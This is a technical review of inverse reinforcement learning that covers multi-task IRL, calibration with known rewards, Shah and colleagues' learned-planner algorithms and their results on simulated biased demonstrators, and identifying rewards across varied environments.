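Researchers were studying many tasks together well before Shah and colleagues, but mostly to learn each task's reward from fewer demonstrations. Multi-task IRL does this by assuming that the rewards in different tasks are similar, and it usually takes the planner as given.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, treat the reward in each task as a draw from a common distribution, which they learn from all the demonstrations. In one experiment, every task had its own reward and one demonstration of 50 steps. Their method improved as the number of tasks grew, while an earlier method that assumed a single reward for all tasks slowly got worse.

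Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf leave the planner partly unknown. In one of their models, the demonstrator follows the softmax rule with an unknown inverse temperature c, which is 1/λ. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to one. This does not fully separate the reward from c, although Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf write that it clearly does. In a one-step choice between two options, rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 with c = 5 give log-odds of 3. Rewards of 0.65 and 0.35, which also add up to one, give the same log-odds with c = 10. So do rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 with c = −5. Only the prior on c, which allows no negative values, rules out this reversed reward. Choosing between the other two depends on that prior and the prior on rewards.

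Their other model drops the softmax rule, which they find awkward and hard to justify, and puts a prior on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. This also makes the negated reward less likely, since a competent demonstrator falls far short of the best policy under that reward. But it requires the observer to assume that the demonstrator is competent.

Pooling data from demonstrators with related rewards can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a 9×9 grid with gold, silver and lava, and three demonstrators: one who likes silver, one who likes gold and one who likes both. They gave their method 1,000 demonstrations from each of two demonstrators and only a few from the third, and it penalised rewards far from the average of the three. In all five runs, it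 found a reward that led to near-optimal behaviour after two demonstrations from the third demonstrator. Standard IRL, using only the third demonstrator's data, needed at least 50 even in its best run. They note that pooling brings no benefit if the rewards are unrelated.

The demonstrations came from the same entropy-regularised planner that the method assumes, so the experiment does not test what happens when the planner is wrong. The resemblance between rewards could not correct a wrong planner either. Suppose φ swaps gold and silver, so that D′ is a planner that mistakes each metal for the other. The silver-lover becomes a gold-lover and vice versa, while the third demonstrator still likes both. If the two metals are worth the same to those who like them, the set of three rewards is the same as before, so their average and the total penalty are unchanged. The method avoids this mistake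 only because it assumes a planner that heads for what the demonstrator values.

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to much larger groups in one environment, such as commuters finding new routes after a train line closes. They assume that each person's log-probabilities of actions are, up to a constant in each state, a weighted mix of a few patterns that everyone shares. The method can then estimate what a station is worth to a commuter who has never used it, if enough other commuters have.

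They tested this in three simulated environments with 128 agents, comparing inferred rewards with the true ones in states an agent had never visited. In a simulated recommender system, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a method that treats each agent separately. In a driving simulation, it was 0.88 compared with 0.74. At the rate they measured, going from 8 agents to 128 would multiply computing time by only about 1.8.

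Tran and colleagues assume that every agent is entropy-regularised with a temperature of exactly 1. They also assume that a known weighted average of the rewards in each state has a known value. If that value is zero, doubling or negating all the rewards doesn't change it, so only the assumed planner rules out those changes. Under this planner, a commuter who takes a packed train because they misjudged how full it would be will look like someone who doesn't mind crowds.

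The assumption about shared patterns cannot help either, because it concerns choice probabilities, and relabelling leaves all of them unchanged. Any assumption that is only about behaviour holds for the relabelled pair whenever it holds for the true one. Tran and colleagues count the focus on choice probabilities as an advantage because it makes the assumption testable.

Knowing part of the reward does help. Gleave and Habryka describe a variant called repeated IRL, which Kareem Amin and colleagues studied in 2017, where the reward in each task is an unknown part common to all the tasks plus a known part that changes. Suppose an experimenter offers the person who picks A 88 per cent of the time one extra unit of reward for choosing B, and A's share falls to 73 per cent. The log-odds of choosing A have fallen from 2 to 1. Under the softmax rule, the temperature is therefore +1, which rules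 out both scaling and negation.

One relabelling still fits. Let φ add 2 to the reward for B in both tasks, so that before the bonus the person wants A and B equally. The relabelled planner subtracts 2 from B before choosing, as someone biased towards the first option on a list might. It also predicts that the person chooses A 88 per cent of the time before the bonus and 73 per cent after it. The observer can learn from the known bonus how strongly the person responds to reward, but needs a task whose whole reward is known to tell whether the person's constant leaning towards A is a want or a bias.

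## Learning the planner on tasks with known rewards

The person who picks A over B 88 per cent of the time may want A, or may just favour whatever is listed first. An experimenter can find out which by replacing A and B with two coloured tokens and paying a dollar for either. If the person still picks the first token 88 per cent of the time, the habit fully explains the original choices, and they have no preference between A and B. If they pick each token about equally often, they want A.

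The token experiment is a calibration task. The observer takes the demonstrator's reward as known and can therefore infer the planner from the behaviour. Shah and colleagues turned this idea into a general method they call Algorithm 1.

### The procedure

The observer starts with a set of triples (w_k, r_k, π_k), each containing an environment, the demonstrator's reward there and the policy they followed. The method has three steps.

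1. Take a neural network f_θ that turns an environment and a reward into a policy, and adjust its parameters θ until f_θ(w_k, r_k) is as close as possible to π_k across all the triples.
2. Freeze θ.
3. For a new task with environment w and policy π, start from a guess at the reward and adjust the guess until f_θ(w, r) is as close as possible to π.

In symbols, with L measuring the mismatch between two policies:

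θ̂ = argmin over θ of Σ L(f_θ(w_k, r_k), π_k)

r̂ = argmin over r of L(f_θ̂(w, r), π)

Both searches use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the mismatch. The first search changes the network and the second changes only the reward. Shah and colleagues compare the second to a technique for studying image classifiers, in which researchers keep a trained network fixed and search for an image that produces a particular response.

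A planner with only one unknown number can be learned without a neural network. Suppose the demonstrator follows the softmax rule with an unknown temperature λ, and the experimenter pays 2 units more for one option than for the other. The demonstrator takes the better-paid option 73 per cent of the time, so the log-odds are 1. The log-odds equal the reward difference divided by λ, so λ = 2. In a new task, the same demonstrator picks A over B 88 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 2. With λ fixed at 2, A must be worth 4 units more than B to the demonstrator, or four dollars more if the payments were in dollars.

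*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the temperature is not identifiable without such a calibration reward. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues mention averaging over all the rewards the person might have as an alternative. But behaviour depends only on r/λ, so the result depends on how likely the observer initially thought large and small rewards were. In their simulations, Ghosal and colleagues fitted the temperature using four calibration rewards and five responses to each, and the resulting reward estimates were about as good as those from the true temperature.

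### Which relabellings survive

A relabelled planner D′(w, r) = D(w, φ⁻¹(r)) fits any behaviour whose rewards are unknown. To fit a calibration triple as well, it has to return the observed policy for the known reward:

D(w_k, φ⁻¹(r_k)) = D(w_k, r_k)

Negation fails this test in any task where the person would act differently if they had the opposite reward, such as a single choice between a dollar and nothing. Doubling also fails if the demonstrator follows the softmax rule, because halving the known reward would change the 73 per cent.

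However, the test applies only to the rewards and environments in the triples. A relabelling passes if it leaves every calibration reward unchanged, even if it changes all the others. The triples would also fit a person who pursues money competently in every paid experiment but acts against their own goals whenever they want anything else.

A preference for simple planners helps somewhat here. It does little to separate a planner-reward pair from its negation, since the two are about equally simple, but it favors a planner that behaves the same way for money and everything else over one that needs an exception. Some exceptions are short and true, though, and an observer who always dismisses them will misread someone like the student who misjudges papers but not dinners.

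### The planner has to carry over

Suppose the person has become more careful by the time of the new task, and λ has fallen from 2 to 1. A choice made 88 per cent of the time now implies a difference of 2, but the observer, still using the old λ, infers 4. Practice alone could lower λ in this way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier methods for learning people's suboptimality assume that a person's policy stays fixed.

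An error of scale does no harm to a helper who serves only this person and maximises only this reward. Every option and every plan looks twice as good or bad as it is, so the best one stays the best. The error matters when something else goes on the other side of the balance. If A costs 3 units more to provide than B, the helper expects a net gain of 1 from providing A and causes a net loss of 1. The same happens if a second person prefers B by 3 units and only one of the two people can have their way. (Even with the right λ, the helper would still have to decide whether four dollars' worth to one person counts the same as four dollars' worth to another.)

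A change in temperature can also matter within one person's reward, if it affects some choices and not others. Suppose the person prefers A to B by 2 and D to C by 3, but the observer infers differences of 4 and 3. Choosing between A with C and B with D, the observer would pick A with C, although the person would be better off with B and D.

How people judge also depends on how they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a driving game in which each move costs a point, each coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. Participants compared pairs of short drives, which can be judged by their total points or by how far their moves fell short of the best possible play. Training people in either rule brought their answers close to it, although the scoring never changed. In a follow-up experiment, participants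 had to apply their training in a new domain, and those trained in one of the rules showed no sign of following it. A planner calibrated on people who have just been trained might therefore describe them badly in other settings.

Calibration can fail even if the demonstrator's planner never changes, because the observer may be fitting the wrong kind of planner. Ghosal and colleagues simulated an optimistic demonstrator, who overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and fitted a softmax temperature to its behaviour. The best-fitting temperature varied with the reward, so the temperature learned with one reward was a poor estimate for another. For a short-sighted demonstrator, the best-fitting temperature stayed nearly constant.

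### The calibration tasks have to cover the new one

An overconfident demonstrator on the grid underestimates the chance of slipping. If the calibration grids contain no bad squares, a slip does little harm, and the demonstrator moves much as a perfect planner would, so the observer learns nothing about the overconfidence. When the demonstrator later walks along the edge of some bad squares, the observer concludes that the demonstrator does not mind landing on them.

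Schwarzer and colleagues show how much data good coverage can require. Their method uses the same kind of known-reward data but trains a network to infer the reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. They tested it on a simulated robot arm picking up and placing an object, using demonstrations in which the arm circles the wrong spot. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 reward-labelled states in each, a robot trained on the inferred reward closed 78 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the inferred-reward figure fell to 2 per cent.

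Some failures came from gaps in the labels. When the labelled states did not cover a region the robot could reach, the inferred reward sometimes peaked in the wrong place, and a robot in training could settle there instead of at the goal.

### Different rewards have to produce different behaviour

Step 3 works only if the planner can be inverted, meaning that two rewards produce the same policy only when they differ in some harmless way. The planner of a demonstrator who always takes the better option can't be inverted. The demonstrator picks A every time, whether it is worth 1 unit more than B or 100 units more, so an observer who knows the planner still learns only which option is better.

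In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe two drivers in traffic. One plans far ahead and behaves the same way whether or not they care much about speed. The other is short-sighted, and merges and stays in lane if they care little about speed, but starts to overtake on the right if they care a lot, even though this gets them ahead only for a moment. An observer who knows this driver is short-sighted can tell how much they care about speed from whether they try to overtake. Chan and colleagues also simulated a range of irrationalities in small random environments. For every type except a distorted sense of gains and losses, some settings let an observer who knew the demonstrator's irrationality learn more about the reward than they would from a perfectly rational demonstrator.

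A demonstrator can also be too short-sighted for its behaviour to be informative about its reward. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.1, so a reward two steps away counted for 1 per cent of its value. All the candidate rewards then explained the behaviour about equally well, and fitting the temperature did not help.

Schwarzer and colleagues found that systematic errors do much less damage than this, as long as the observer can undo them. In a simpler task, the arm reached for a wrong point set by a fixed rule, such as the goal's mirror image, and their method still inferred rewards that led to near-optimal behaviour. The method also learned from demonstrations in which the arm only gestured towards where the object should go and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the reward inferred from these gestures closed 82 per cent of the distance.

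### How a reward comes to be known

Experimental economists have long needed to know what their participants want, and they usually solve this problem by paying them. *Experimental economics* (Vernon Smith, 1976) set out the theory behind this, which Smith called induced value. It assumes nonsatiation, meaning that a person who can choose freely between two alternatives that differ only in how much money they bring will take the one that brings more. An experimenter can then give worthless tokens any value by promising to buy them back at set prices. Smith later explained that without the right to claim the money, a participant has no more reason to buy tokens than an investor would have to buy Chrysler shares that carried no claim on the company's earnings.

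Nonsatiation implies that people prefer larger payments to smaller ones, which is enough for many experiments on markets. Calibrating a temperature also requires knowing how much more they value the larger payment, because the log-odds depend on the size of the difference, and the step from ten dollars to twenty may matter less than the step from nothing to ten. In his interview with Shah, Filan suggested paying in lottery tickets. For anyone who wants the prize and maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth twice as much as one. But this assumes that the person treats probabilities correctly, which a calibration task may be meant to test.

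Game scores and instructions cost less than payments but rely more on the participant's cooperation. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an experimenter can "incept" a reward into someone's head.

Outside the laboratory, observers have to rely on what they already believe about people's goals. Shah told Filan that assuming known rewards was unrealistic in practice, but he and his colleagues argue in their paper that we have strong prior beliefs about what people are trying to do, and can use those beliefs to judge how well people do it. Sometimes knowing a small part of the reward is enough to judge skill. In a 2017 study cited by Schwarzer and colleagues, Milliken and Hollinger estimated people's driving skill from the premise that drivers do not want to hit obstacles. Others have used known tasks to learn what people believe about how their environment works.

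### What else participants want

Participants who like money may want other things too. Smith qualified his own theory because making decisions takes effort, people may value points in a game for their own sake, and they may care what others earn. Participants may also be bored or hope to please the experimenter.

Suppose one option pays 2 units more than the other but also takes 1 unit more effort. The true difference in reward is 1, so a person who chooses this option 73 per cent of the time has a temperature λ of 1. An experimenter who knows only the payment concludes that λ = 2. In the next task, where neither option takes effort, the experimenter's estimate of the reward difference is twice the true value, just as if the person's planner had changed between tasks.

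Raising the payments until effort hardly matters would make mistakes too rare for the experimenter to measure the temperature. With a payment difference of 20, ignoring the effort causes an error of only about 5 per cent, but at a temperature of 1 this person would choose the worse option only about six times in a billion.

Varying the payment works better. If the person chooses the better-paid option 73 per cent of the time when it pays 2 more and 88 per cent of the time when it pays 3 more, one extra unit raises the log-odds by 1, so λ = 1. A payment difference of 2 alone would then give log-odds of 2, but the observed log-odds are 1, so something worth 1 unit counts against the better-paid option. The experimenter can't tell whether it is a dislike of effort or a bias, but has the right temperature either way. This works only if the unknown influence stays constant and the person doesn't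 concentrate harder for larger sums. Boredom grows during a session, so the experimenter should also shuffle the payments rather than raise them in order.

### Whether the reward is really known

A deeper objection is that calibration assumes what it is supposed to find out. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that observation alone cannot reveal a person's reward also applies to calibration rewards. They say that in practice we could tell whether Alice, a poker player, wants Bob's money or wants to flatter him by watching her play when she knows his hand, but that interpreting her play would rely on many normative assumptions. Paying demonstrators does not avoid the problem. *Early Development of Experimental Economics* argues that induced-value theory, as Smith used it, was closely tied to his own view of how preferences relate to demand.

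If the observer is wrong about the rewards in the known tasks, the error carries over to new ones. If the demonstrator's real reward is φ(r_k) whenever the observer records r_k, the fitted planner is D(w, φ(r)), and in a new task with true reward r the observer infers φ⁻¹(r). Suppose a parent plays a board game with a small child and tries to lose. An observer who records that the parent wants to win will fit a planner that chooses the opposite of what the parent wants. When the parent later picks A over B in a shop, the observer will infer that they wanted B. An observer who allows only positive temperatures would do a little better, because the closest fit would be a parent who moves at random, which might lead the observer to suspect a mistake.

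Calling a reward known is therefore a normative assumption, but it can be a much safer one than those it replaces. We can be far more confident that most people offered a dollar or nothing want the dollar than that they choose their careers by the softmax rule. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions will make it possible to infer the rest from data. Calibration uses assumptions about easy cases to learn about hard ones, provided that the same planner applies to both.

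Experimenters can also check calibration tasks against each other. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to steer around a grid with slippery controls, and to compare pairs of routes, under each of five reward functions. For each reward, they fitted the temperature on the other four and then tried to infer the fifth. Fitting the temperature worked better than assuming a temperature of 1 for steering, and no worse for comparisons. This check can reveal a temperature that differs between tasks, but not a participant who misunderstood all five rewards in the same way, because the experimenters use the instructions as the correct answers.

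Chan and colleagues worried that experimenters who were wrong about how their participants were irrational would stay wrong about what the participants wanted. So they used simulated demonstrators instead of people, because a programmer chooses a simulated demonstrator's reward and therefore knows it. Shah and colleagues also tested Algorithm 1 on simulated demonstrators.

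## A simulated test of learned planners

Algorithm 1 needs a differentiable network that can imitate many ways of planning, so that gradient descent can be used to infer a reward from a policy. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a design from *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016).

### A neural network that plans

Value iteration computes an optimal policy by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation, starting with a value of zero for every state. Each round calculates Q-values from the previous round's values, then sets each state's new value to the highest Q-value in that state.

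Suppose one square on the grid gives a reward of 1 for every step spent there, all other squares give nothing, γ is 0.95 and the demonstrator never slips. After the first round, only the rewarded square has any value. After the second, it is worth 1.95 and its neighbours 0.95. After the third, these values are 2.85 and 1.85, and squares two steps away are worth 0.90. Value spreads outwards by one step per round until a demonstrator anywhere on the grid can find the reward by always moving to the most valuable neighbouring square.

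Tamar and colleagues noticed that each round of value iteration consists of two operations that image-recognition networks already use. A convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of that pixel and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere in the image. Max-pooling keeps the largest of several numbers. If the grid is treated as an image whose pixels are the values of the squares, a convolution computes the expected future value of an action from every square. For example, if a step up succeeds 80 per cent of the time and slips left or right 10 per cent of the time each, its expected future value is 0.76 times the value of the square above plus 0.095 times the value of each of the squares to the left and right. A full round consists of one convolution for each action, followed by taking the maximum across actions.

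Training sets the weights in a value iteration network, so the observer doesn't have to say in advance which bias to look for. For example, an overconfident demonstrator might plan as if an upward step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, and the network can copy this by learning a weight of 0.855 instead of 0.76.

On small new mazes (16×16), Tamar and colleagues' network reached the goal 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.6 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network.

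However, the weights are the same at every square, so they can't represent a wall blocking a step in one place but not in another. Tamar and colleagues' network handled this with a first layer that converted the map into an internal reward, which was strongly negative at obstacles. Shah and colleagues added another convolution to this part of the network. These layers sit between the reward the observer supplies and the planning, so they can act as the relabelling rule φ. Flipping the signs of some of their weights is enough to turn a planner that seeks reward into one that avoids it.

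The number of rounds also matters, since a network with too few is short-sighted however well it is trained. Tamar and colleagues used more rounds on larger grids, and in one experiment used 20 for 16×16 maps. Shah and colleagues used 10 rounds on 14×14 grids.

### Starting from an optimal planner

Algorithm 2 has four steps and is for an observer who has no calibration tasks. Instead of known rewards, it uses the near-optimality assumption that the demonstrator's planner is close to one that maximises reward.

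1. Generate random grids and rewards, and compute the optimal policy for each.
2. Train the network to imitate these policies.
3. Freeze the network and infer a first guess at the demonstrator's rewards from their behaviour.
4. Adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit the behaviour as well as possible.

The first three steps are ordinary IRL with an approximately optimal planner. Any learning about the demonstrator's biases happens in step 4, which solves

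(θ̂, r̂_1, …, r̂_n) = argmin over θ and r_1, …, r_n of Σ L(f_θ(w_i, r_i), π_i)

Relabelled pairs can satisfy this joint fit as well as the true pair can. The formula doesn't penalize departures from optimal planning, so the assumption affects the result only through the starting point. Gradient descent moves in small steps and tends to settle on a good fit near where it started. The negated planner would fit equally well, but the network would normally have to pass through planners that fit badly before reaching it.

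Shah and colleagues don't define how close to optimal is close enough. In practice, Algorithm 2 relies on two networks having similar weights. This differs from earning a similar amount of reward, which is probably what most people would mean by a nearly optimal planner.

Unlike calibration, the near-optimality assumption does not require tasks with known rewards. It can also succeed where calibration fails, as with the parent who tries to lose a board game. An observer who assumes that the parent plays competently will correctly conclude that the parent wants to lose.

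The student with the late papers is a harder case, because their behavior looks closest to optimal if we assume they want to start late. As a calibration task, an experimenter could pay students to finish early and see whether they still start late.

Algorithm 2 has no good way to correct this kind of mistake. If step 3 finds rewards that explain the behaviour perfectly under an optimal planner, step 4 has nothing to improve and the network stays the same. The algorithm can therefore learn about a bias only from behaviour that an optimal planner could not reproduce with any reward.

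### Twelve demonstrators on random grids

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on random 14×14 grids. Each grid had seven squares with non-zero rewards, all reachable from the start, and walls covered at most half of the grid. In the version that Schwarzer and colleagues later reran, moves slipped 20 per cent of the time, each move carried a penalty of 0.01 and γ was 0.95.

One simulated demonstrator was optimal and five had systematic biases. The biased ones included the short-sighted planner, which Shah and colleagues call myopic, and the overconfident planner. An underconfident planner overestimated the chance of slipping and took long detours around dangers it was unlikely to meet.

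The other two were hyperbolic discounters, which discount the near future much more steeply than the far future. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but some of them switch to the $100 once it is available immediately. The naive discounter did not foresee such switches, so it set off for a large reward, passed close to a small one and stayed at the small one. The sophisticated discounter foresaw the temptation and avoided it by taking a longer and more dangerous route.

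Each of these six also had a noisy version that chose actions by the softmax rule, making twelve demonstrators in all. For each one, Shah and colleagues used 8,000 policies. Algorithm 1 learned the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 inferred all 8,000 rewards, although it also trained on 7,000 simulated optimal policies. Shah and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times with different random seeds.

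They compared these algorithms with two fixed assumptions, that the demonstrator is optimal and that it is a Boltzmann planner. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the same kind of network to imitate each of these planners and then inferred rewards through it. They scored each inferred reward by having an optimal planner pursue it and measuring the true reward the planner earned, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

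The last column of the table gives Shah and colleagues' averages. The other two columns average their results separately for the six demonstrators without noise and the six with noise.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 (known rewards) | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
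| Algorithm 2 (near-optimality) | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Joint training from a random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner, not learned | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

On average, both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions, which is what Shah and colleagues set out to test. But most of the advantage comes from learning whether the demonstrator is noisy. Without noise, assuming optimality did as well as either algorithm, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. An observer who knew only which demonstrators were noisy, and picked the better fixed assumption for each group, would have averaged 85.7 per cent, less than a percentage point below Algorithm 2.

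Algorithm 1 beat the Boltzmann assumption by almost four points overall, and nearly all of that gain came from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. It scored 98.5 per cent on the naive one and 98.8 per cent on the sophisticated one, while the Boltzmann assumption scored 77.3 and 74.5. This is the experiment's best evidence that a learned planner can correct for a systematic bias, but the result depended on known rewards. Algorithm 2 scored only 75.8 and 77.0 on the same two demonstrators.

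Known rewards did not always help. Algorithm 1, which uses them, did worse than Algorithm 2 on the overconfident demonstrator, with and without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that Algorithm 2 benefits from starting with an optimal planner because most of their demonstrators were close to optimal. An observer could use both known rewards and the assumption of near-optimality by starting Algorithm 1 from the same optimal planner, but Shah and colleagues did not report that combination.

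### Good predictions from worthless rewards

Shah and colleagues also trained the planner and the rewards jointly from a random start, to see how much the optimal start mattered. The rewards inferred from the random start were nearly useless. Alternating between training the planner and training the rewards did no better, scoring −3.9 per cent.

Yet joint training from a random start predicted moves best on grids with the same rewards but different walls, getting 62 to 73 per cent right, depending on the demonstrator. For the optimal demonstrator, it got 72.4 per cent right, compared with 63.6 for Algorithm 2 and 25.7 for the exact planner. The ranking was reversed for the inferred rewards, where joint training scored 2.6 per cent, Algorithm 2 scored 88.5 and the exact planner scored 98.1.

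This was a fairly demanding test of prediction, because moving the walls changes the best route and a method that had only memorised the old moves would have failed. (Many squares have several equally good moves, which lowers every method's accuracy.) Even so, the test did not reveal that the rewards were wrong. An observer who chose between methods by testing their predictions on held-out behaviour, as machine learning researchers normally do, would have chosen the one with the useless rewards.

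The score of 2.6 per cent and its margin of error are the same for all twelve demonstrators. Unless the table contains a mistake, this suggests that an optimal planner did much the same thing with the inferred rewards whichever demonstrator they came from. The differences between the demonstrators must then have been in the learned planner, or in features of the rewards that only the learned planner could use.

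### The cost of approximate planning

The abstract of the published paper concludes that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner. The evidence comes from the optimal demonstrator, where replacing the network with soft value iteration raised the score to 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for Algorithm 1. Soft value iteration is an exact calculation that uses a smoothed maximum so that gradient descent can work through it.

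The paper's text gives 86.2 per cent for Algorithm 2, but its full table lists that figure under the version that alternates between planner and rewards. The joint version, which the paper describes as Algorithm 2, scored 88.5 per cent. Using the table's figures, the gap is about ten points rather than twelve, which makes little difference to the argument.

A more serious problem is that soft value iteration was the right model for this demonstrator. It averaged 71.9 per cent over all twelve demonstrators, well below both learning algorithms. It scored 8.7 per cent on both the demonstrator whose only fault was noise and the noisy overconfident one. Oddly, it scored 92.1 per cent on the noisy underconfident one, a difference Shah and colleagues do not explain.

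Comparing the exact planner with the network that imitates an optimal planner gives the cleanest measure of the loss from approximation, because both make much the same assumption about the demonstrator. Without noise, the network scores about 9 points lower than the exact planner, and learning the bias adds almost nothing, so the main claim holds. With noise, the network scores less than 1 point lower, while learning the bias adds about 38 points with Algorithm 2 and 45 with Algorithm 1. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, approximation loses about 5 points and learning the bias adds about 20. Even compared with the Boltzmann assumption, learning the bias adds 7 to 10 points.

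The claim therefore holds for consistent demonstrators but not for the whole set. Shah and colleagues did not test an exact planner with an adjustable amount of noise, which might have done well on both groups. It would be an example of the middle ground they finally recommend, between learning everything from data and assuming a particular bias.

### How hard the test was

The simulated biases did little damage, so a method that learned them had little room to improve the score. Without noise, the exact planner, which assumes every demonstrator is unbiased, still scored between 96 and 99 per cent on all but the myopic demonstrator, where it scored 87.5 per cent.

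Shah and colleagues offer an explanation for this. If a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes optimality can identify that square, and a planner can then earn nearly the maximum by going there and staying. The score therefore depends mostly on finding one square out of seven. A reward function that got the other six wrong could still score well, and so could one that treated the route to the best square as valuable in itself. A helper who had to weigh one of the demonstrator's wants against another would need to know much more about the reward than which square is best.

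The near-optimality assumption was also easy to satisfy, since none of the demonstrators worked against its own goals or reliably missed them as the student does. The results do not show how far from optimal a demonstrator can be before Algorithm 2 infers the wrong rewards.

The experiment included no people, partly because Shah and colleagues wanted a lot of data. A policy specifies what the demonstrator would do in every open square, and at least half of each grid was open, so 8,000 policies contain at least 784,000 choices. The researchers' algorithms can learn from observed routes instead of full policies, but the experiments don't show how many routes would be enough.

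### Doing without a planner

Schwarzer and colleagues reran this benchmark 30 times with their own method, which skips the planner. For every demonstrator, it scored close to the maximum and matched or beat Algorithm 1.

This supports part of Shah and colleagues' diagnosis. The behaviour evidently contained enough information to recover good rewards, so Algorithm 1's losses came from how it learned and inverted the planner, as Schwarzer and colleagues suggest. But their result weakens the case for learning a planner when known rewards are available, and it doesn't help an observer who doesn't know any rewards.

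A drawback of inferring rewards directly from behaviour is that the network also learns which rewards are common. After training on thousands of grids with seven rewarded squares, it will tend to interpret new behaviour as the pursuit of seven rewarded squares. A planner describes how the demonstrator would pursue any reward, so in principle it can still be accurate when the demonstrator wants something unusual.

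*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) also avoids learning a general planner. Its example is a person who always walks to the grocery shop through a park to the north, although going east first would be just as quick. If this person sets off east, they are probably going to work instead. The method learns a separate policy for each possible goal from earlier demonstrations, then finds the one that best matches a new, unfinished route. In grid experiments with habitual routes like this one, it recognised the goal almost perfectly, while a method based on optimal behaviour did little better than guessing. However, it can only recognise goals for which it has demonstrations.

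### Better planners since 2019

Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve as neural networks became better at planning, and the networks have improved a great deal. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the original value iteration network never reached the goal in 35×35 mazes when the route took more than 60 steps. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports a related failure, in which the network often gets stuck at a local peak of its value map and stops moving.

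Wang and colleagues made two main changes. Their network calculates separate weights for each square from the map around it, so it can represent a wall as something that blocks movement rather than as a place to avoid. They also trained networks with thousands of rounds by comparing the output of intermediate rounds, as well as the last, with the correct route. With 5,000 rounds, the network solved nearly all 100×100 mazes, including some that needed 1,800 steps.

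However, they trained and tested it on finding short routes, not on inferring rewards. A stronger network should reduce the number of points lost to approximation, which was about nine for the consistent demonstrators, but it would not make the joint fit less ambiguous. More flexible weights let the network represent more planners, including more relabelled ones, so the observer would depend even more on the optimal start or on known rewards. No published study appears to have repeated Algorithm 2 with one of these newer networks.

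Researchers who infer planners and rewards together have mostly restricted the planner instead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) assumes that people search for a plan with limited effort, carry out part of it and then search again. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, fix the search procedure and learn how long each person runs it. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn both the reward and how far ahead to plan.

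*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) allows more freedom by estimating the reward together with the demonstrator's beliefs about how the environment works, which may be wrong in many ways at once. The method assumes that the demonstrator plans sensibly given those beliefs, as the overconfident demonstrator does on the grid. A prior expresses how accurate the observer expects the beliefs to be. This resembles the near-optimality assumption, but the observer can state its strength explicitly instead of leaving it to the starting point of gradient descent. In simulated robotics tasks, Wei and colleagues found that a strong prior in favour of accurate beliefs produced robust policies, and their algorithms outperformed earlier ones that also learn only from recorded data.

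## Identifying the reward from behaviour under different dynamics

Even an observer who knows exactly how the demonstrator plans usually can't work out the reward from behaviour in one environment. A commuter who crosses a bridge every morning may like the bridge or want something on the far side, and a perfect planner would cross either way. If the bridge closes and the commuter takes a ferry to the same spot, the second explanation looks more likely. The varied-environments strategy makes this kind of test systematic.

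### Experiments on an optimal demonstrator

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer choose the environments. The demonstrator always acts optimally and has a reward that depends only on the state.

No experiment can detect some differences between rewards, such as an added constant or a change of scale. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and treat it as a choice of units. They rescale every reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, and they prove that any two rewards that still differ lead to different behaviour in at least one environment. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour in any environment. They therefore require correct answers only when the demonstrator's reward is not constant.

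By contrast, the observer can resolve experimental unidentifiability by finding the right environment. In one of their mazes, the demonstrator always takes the shortest path to a square x, which sometimes leads through a square y. The reward could be at x alone or at both squares. Moving the walls reveals that y is also rewarding, and that the demonstrator prefers it to x when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If the discount factor is 0.8 and no other square is rewarding, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21 per cent) of what x is worth.

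An experimenter with complete control over the dynamics can measure the whole reward in this way. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states. To find the best, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator choose which state in each pair to remain in. The preferred state from each pair goes on to the next round, so the number of candidates halves each time. The same procedure finds the worst state.

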